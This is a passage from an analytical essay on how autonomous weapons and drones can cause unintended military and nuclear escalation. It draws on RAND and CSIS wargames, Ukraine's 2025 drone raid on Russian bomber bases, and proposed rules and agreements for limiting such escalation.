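The example assumes that the weapons are allowed to fire without human approval, that each side detects every attack, and that both have enough weapons in range. It also assumes that each reply is stronger than the attack before it, which can happen even if nobody programs the software to escalate. If both sides try to reply exactly in kind but overestimate each incoming attack by 10 per cent, perhaps because they count decoys as armed drones, the violence grows just as fast.

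Speed alone does not make the violence grow. If each reply were 10 per cent weaker than the attack before it, 24 replies would reduce the violence to 8 per cent of its starting level, and faster machines would reach that level sooner.

The two sides can also run out of weapons. If the first attack uses ten drones, the whole sequence uses about 980. If each side has only 300 drones within range, they would run short at about the twentieth reply. They might then stop, or they might widen the war by using missiles based further away.

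A government could interrupt the exchange by requiring a person's approval after every sixth reply. At the first check, the attacks would be only 1.8 times as strong as at the start. The person would have a chance to notice a mistake if they reviewed the exchange before approving further attacks.

One side can stop the escalation alone. If side A always replies 10 per cent more strongly than it was attacked, but side B replies 20 per cent more weakly, each pair of replies multiplies the strength of the attacks by 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88. After 24 replies, the attacks are about a fifth as strong as the first one, though B takes more damage than it inflicts. In general, the exchange fades whenever the product of the two sides' multipliers is below 1. This works only if A's software keeps following its rule. A's commanders might instead see B's restraint as weakness and order a larger attack.

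### What the wargames found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation. The players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. This seems dangerous, because a government that switches its weapons to automatic to look determined gives up some of the control it would need to stop an exchange of fire.

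RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A person might realise that an unusually weak reply was an offer to stop, whereas software might detect only a small attack and respond to it. RAND calls its study exploratory, and a single game can show that fast machines might cause escalation but not how often.

The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. This fits the argument that a state shows its resolve by risking its people. Yet RAND found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally's security. Perhaps having to kill more people deters an attacker, while an ally cares mainly about how much force is there to help it.

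CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled test from early 2023. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, took the role of Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how extensive Purple's AI was. Over three rounds, Purple moved from a standoff to limited missile strikes and then to conventional strikes across the region.

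In the opening round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups did not differ significantly in how forceful their choices were. In later rounds, they also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. CSIS concluded that levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy.

That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games tested the effect of knowing about the AI rather than the effect of how much AI the rival had. The organisers had also fixed Purple's moves in advance, so players could neither set off a runaway exchange nor calm one down. With only 29 players, the games may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States, and for games that vary the level of AI.

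The groups did differ significantly in the last round. Players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose a more aggressive conventional response, which they described as "escalating to de-escalate". In the opening round, they had chosen the mildest options less often, 4 times compared with 10 in the other group. The other players trusted Purple's network to notice weak signals, so they saw more point in sending them.

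CSIS's results don't contradict RAND's. RAND's game included weapons that acted at machine speed, while CSIS studied people making decisions about a rival that used AI. The CSIS results suggest that secrecy about a robotic force may be dangerous even when people make all the decisions.

### Machines that can afford to wait

Robots could also prevent some unwanted escalation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was coming towards them. If nobody at the battery had been in danger, the army could have programmed it to hold fire until it was more certain, and accepted the risk of losing a launcher. A machine also feels no fear, or anger when another machine is destroyed beside it.

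For example, suppose an uncrewed launcher is worth $100 million and its software estimates a 90 per cent chance that an approaching object is a missile. Holding fire would cost $90 million on average. Firing carries a 10 per cent chance of hitting a harmless aircraft, so the army should wait if it thinks such a mistake would cost more than $900 million. A mistake that brought another country into the war would cost far more. If soldiers were at the launcher, the army would also have to weigh their lives, and the soldiers would be unlikely to wait.

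Drones also remove one source of pressure on leaders. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China held its crew for 11 days. If both aircraft had been uncrewed, no one would have died or been detained, and the two governments could have taken longer to find out what had happened. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation can also give leaders more time by processing information faster and carrying out their orders reliably.

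A commander can change a rule about holding fire, and an enemy who discovers the rule can exploit it, for example by sending drones that look harmless until they are too close to stop. Such rules are most useful early in a crisis, when losing a few machines matters little. They are harder to keep when the machines defend a capital, or when a government with few interceptors left feels pressure to strike first.

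Programmed restraint also depends on whether the designers foresaw the situation. Horowitz and colleagues note that systems built on fixed rules often perform poorly in new circumstances. A person can decide that an order no longer makes sense, which may be useful when a war begins.

### When a raid reaches nuclear forces

An attack can widen a war even if every weapon hits the target its commander intended. Many radars, satellites and communications links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) calls this overlap "entanglement" and describes two ways it could lead to nuclear war. In "misinterpreted warning", a state destroys a radar to help its conventional missiles get through, and the radar's owner thinks the attacker is preparing a nuclear strike. In the "damage-limitation window", a state that is losing its warning systems may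 fear that it will soon be unable to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, and so feel pressure to act while it still can.

Drones make such targets easier to reach. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small FPV drones, which its agents had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks near the bases. They struck four bases, two of them more than 1,600 kilometres from Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*

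Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, confirmed that at least 22 were heavily damaged or destroyed, according to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* In *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, Starchak (2025) counts at least seven Tu-95MS bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, among the losses.

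Accounts differ on whether people or software chose the aircraft. CSIS reports that the drones found and struck their targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025), the arms control expert Pavel Podvig says operators reportedly chose the targets themselves. He also thinks Ukraine took care to hit only the kinds of bomber Russia used against it, and left the Tu-160s alone. Some of that restraint may have been unintended, because one truck carrying drones reportedly caught fire on its way to another bomber base.

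Russia had warned that it could respond to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine covered attacks that threatened the existence of the state. In November 2024 it lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to sovereignty and territorial integrity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The doctrine also covers attacks on important military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".

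CSIS thinks the June attack met this last condition, but Podvig disagrees because the attack did not endanger Russia's ability to retaliate. Podvig's reading seems better. Russia deploys about 700 missiles and bombers for strategic nuclear use, so even if all 22 aircraft had been among them, the attack would have removed only about 3 per cent. Russia would retaliate mostly with land-based and submarine-launched missiles. The doctrine also permits a nuclear response without requiring one.

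Russia responded with conventional strikes. The Kremlin confirmed that President Vladimir Putin had told President Trump that Russia would retaliate (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin Confirms Putin Raised Retaliation to Ukraine’s Airbase Attacks*, 2025). On the night of 5 June, Russian missiles and drones killed four people in Kyiv, three of them emergency workers (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Four killed and at least 20 injured as Putin wreaks revenge*, 2025). Strikes on Kharkiv on 7 June killed another four. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported that American officials thought the main retaliation was still to come.

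It is hard to say how much of Russia's bombing of Kyiv that week was retaliation for the attack on its bases. Russia had launched 472 drones at Ukraine the night before the attack, its largest wave up to then, and might have bombed Kyiv anyway. There was no public sign that Russia had changed the readiness of its nuclear forces.

Russia had reacted more sharply in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones attacked radars that watch for nuclear missiles. A deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned the United States that Russia's response could be "asymmetrical". CSIS attributes the difference to Western involvement, real or perceived, which seems to provoke Russia more than attacks Ukraine makes alone. Another possible explanation, based on Acton's theory, is that losing a warning radar is more alarming than losing a few bombers. The two attacks differed in both respects, so comparing them cannot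 show which mattered more.

In the last round of CSIS's games, Purple's conventional strikes hit Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases. Both groups of players responded with conventional force. This is mildly reassuring, though players know that nobody will die if they misjudge.

*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, stresses that Russia's nuclear threats did not stop Ukraine from attacking. Ukraine has continued to strike Russian air bases. In November 2026 it said it had damaged three MiG-31s, a type Russia uses to launch Kinzhal missiles (Cole, 2026, *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets*). Russia held three days of nuclear drills in May (Sobhan, 2026, *Russia begins nuclear drills amid intensifying drone war*), but nothing links them to a particular attack.

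Ukraine may reasonably conclude that it can attack bombers without provoking a nuclear response. The danger is that someone applies this lesson to a different target that the same small drones might reach, such as a missile submarine in port. Missile Matters argues that destroying one would be far more escalatory than destroying bombers, since Russia relies on its submarines to be able to retaliate.

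Russia could also respond in ways that take years to show. Starchak expects that it may build more missiles to make up for its lost bombers, while inspectors no longer check its arsenal. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the more a state fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more willing it may be to accept risky automation in its nuclear forces. Repeated raids could therefore make a later false alarm more dangerous, even if none of them provoked a nuclear response at the time.

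### Rules for avoiding unwanted escalation

Existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air often assume that people are aboard. Some require a lookout, which an uncrewed vessel cannot have, and others mention only crewed ships and aircraft. Tom Shugart of CNAS and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution tested possible new rules in an exercise that Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* described in early 2024. Experts played out a South China Sea crisis set six years in the future, in which the United States and China both had large uncrewed forces. The options ranged from an American statement of norms to detailed negotiations with China.

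The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused to follow them. Shugart thinks the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. Predictable American craft would remove one source of confusion, and the feedback example shows that one side's restraint alone can stop an exchange from growing. But officials, not the participants, would have to keep to the rules while Chinese craft ignored them.

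An agreement on autonomous incidents would go further by committing both sides to explain malfunctions and consult quickly after a collision or an unintended attack. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is an obvious model. Such an agreement would matter most when a government could not tell who had attacked it, a problem that Starchak raises about drones launched secretly from inside a country. A government might still call a deliberate attack a malfunction, so its explanation would be more credible if it shared the machine's records.

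Paint, lights or a radio signal would mark a craft as autonomous, so that other forces could allow for odd behaviour and avoid treating every wrong turn as a threat. In wartime a radio signal would also show the enemy where the craft was, so armies would probably switch it off. The Patriot losses also suggest that marking might fail. The Defense Science Board found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, even though everyone involved wanted it to work.

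Most of these measures remain proposals, and those that governments have adopted are narrower:

| Measure | What governments have adopted |
|---|---|
| General principles for military AI | A non-binding declaration that the United States launched in 2023; more than 50 countries sent representatives to a meeting about it in 2024 |
| Rules for encounters | Agreements written for ships and aircraft with crews; the rules in the CNAS and Hoover exercise were proposals |
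| Agreement on autonomous incidents | The 1972 US–Soviet agreement is a precedent, but it was not written for autonomous craft |
| Marking of autonomous craft | A proposal |
| Limits near nuclear sites | India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors |

Governments can act without waiting for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which could eventually add binding limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) considers unilateral measures the most promising way, for now, to reduce the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. It recommends that the Pentagon consider this risk when it buys weapons, plans wars and manages crises. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, which required changes to software, displays and training but no foreign government's consent.

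An autonomous weapon could easily be programmed not to attack inside certain coordinates around nuclear sites. Getting governments to agree on the coordinates would be much harder. The US may already have set some informal limits for Ukraine. Podvig suspects that American officials hinted that Ukraine should be careful with certain targets.

Russia uses the same bombers and crews for conventional raids on Ukraine and for nuclear missions, so a ban on attacking bomber bases would protect the aircraft that attack Ukrainian cities. Ukraine would have no reason to accept it. The ban would be more acceptable if Russia based its nuclear bombers separately and kept them out of the war. But Starchak notes that Russia has only four airfields suitable for permanently basing its heavy bombers, so separating them would require new runways as well as a new agreement.
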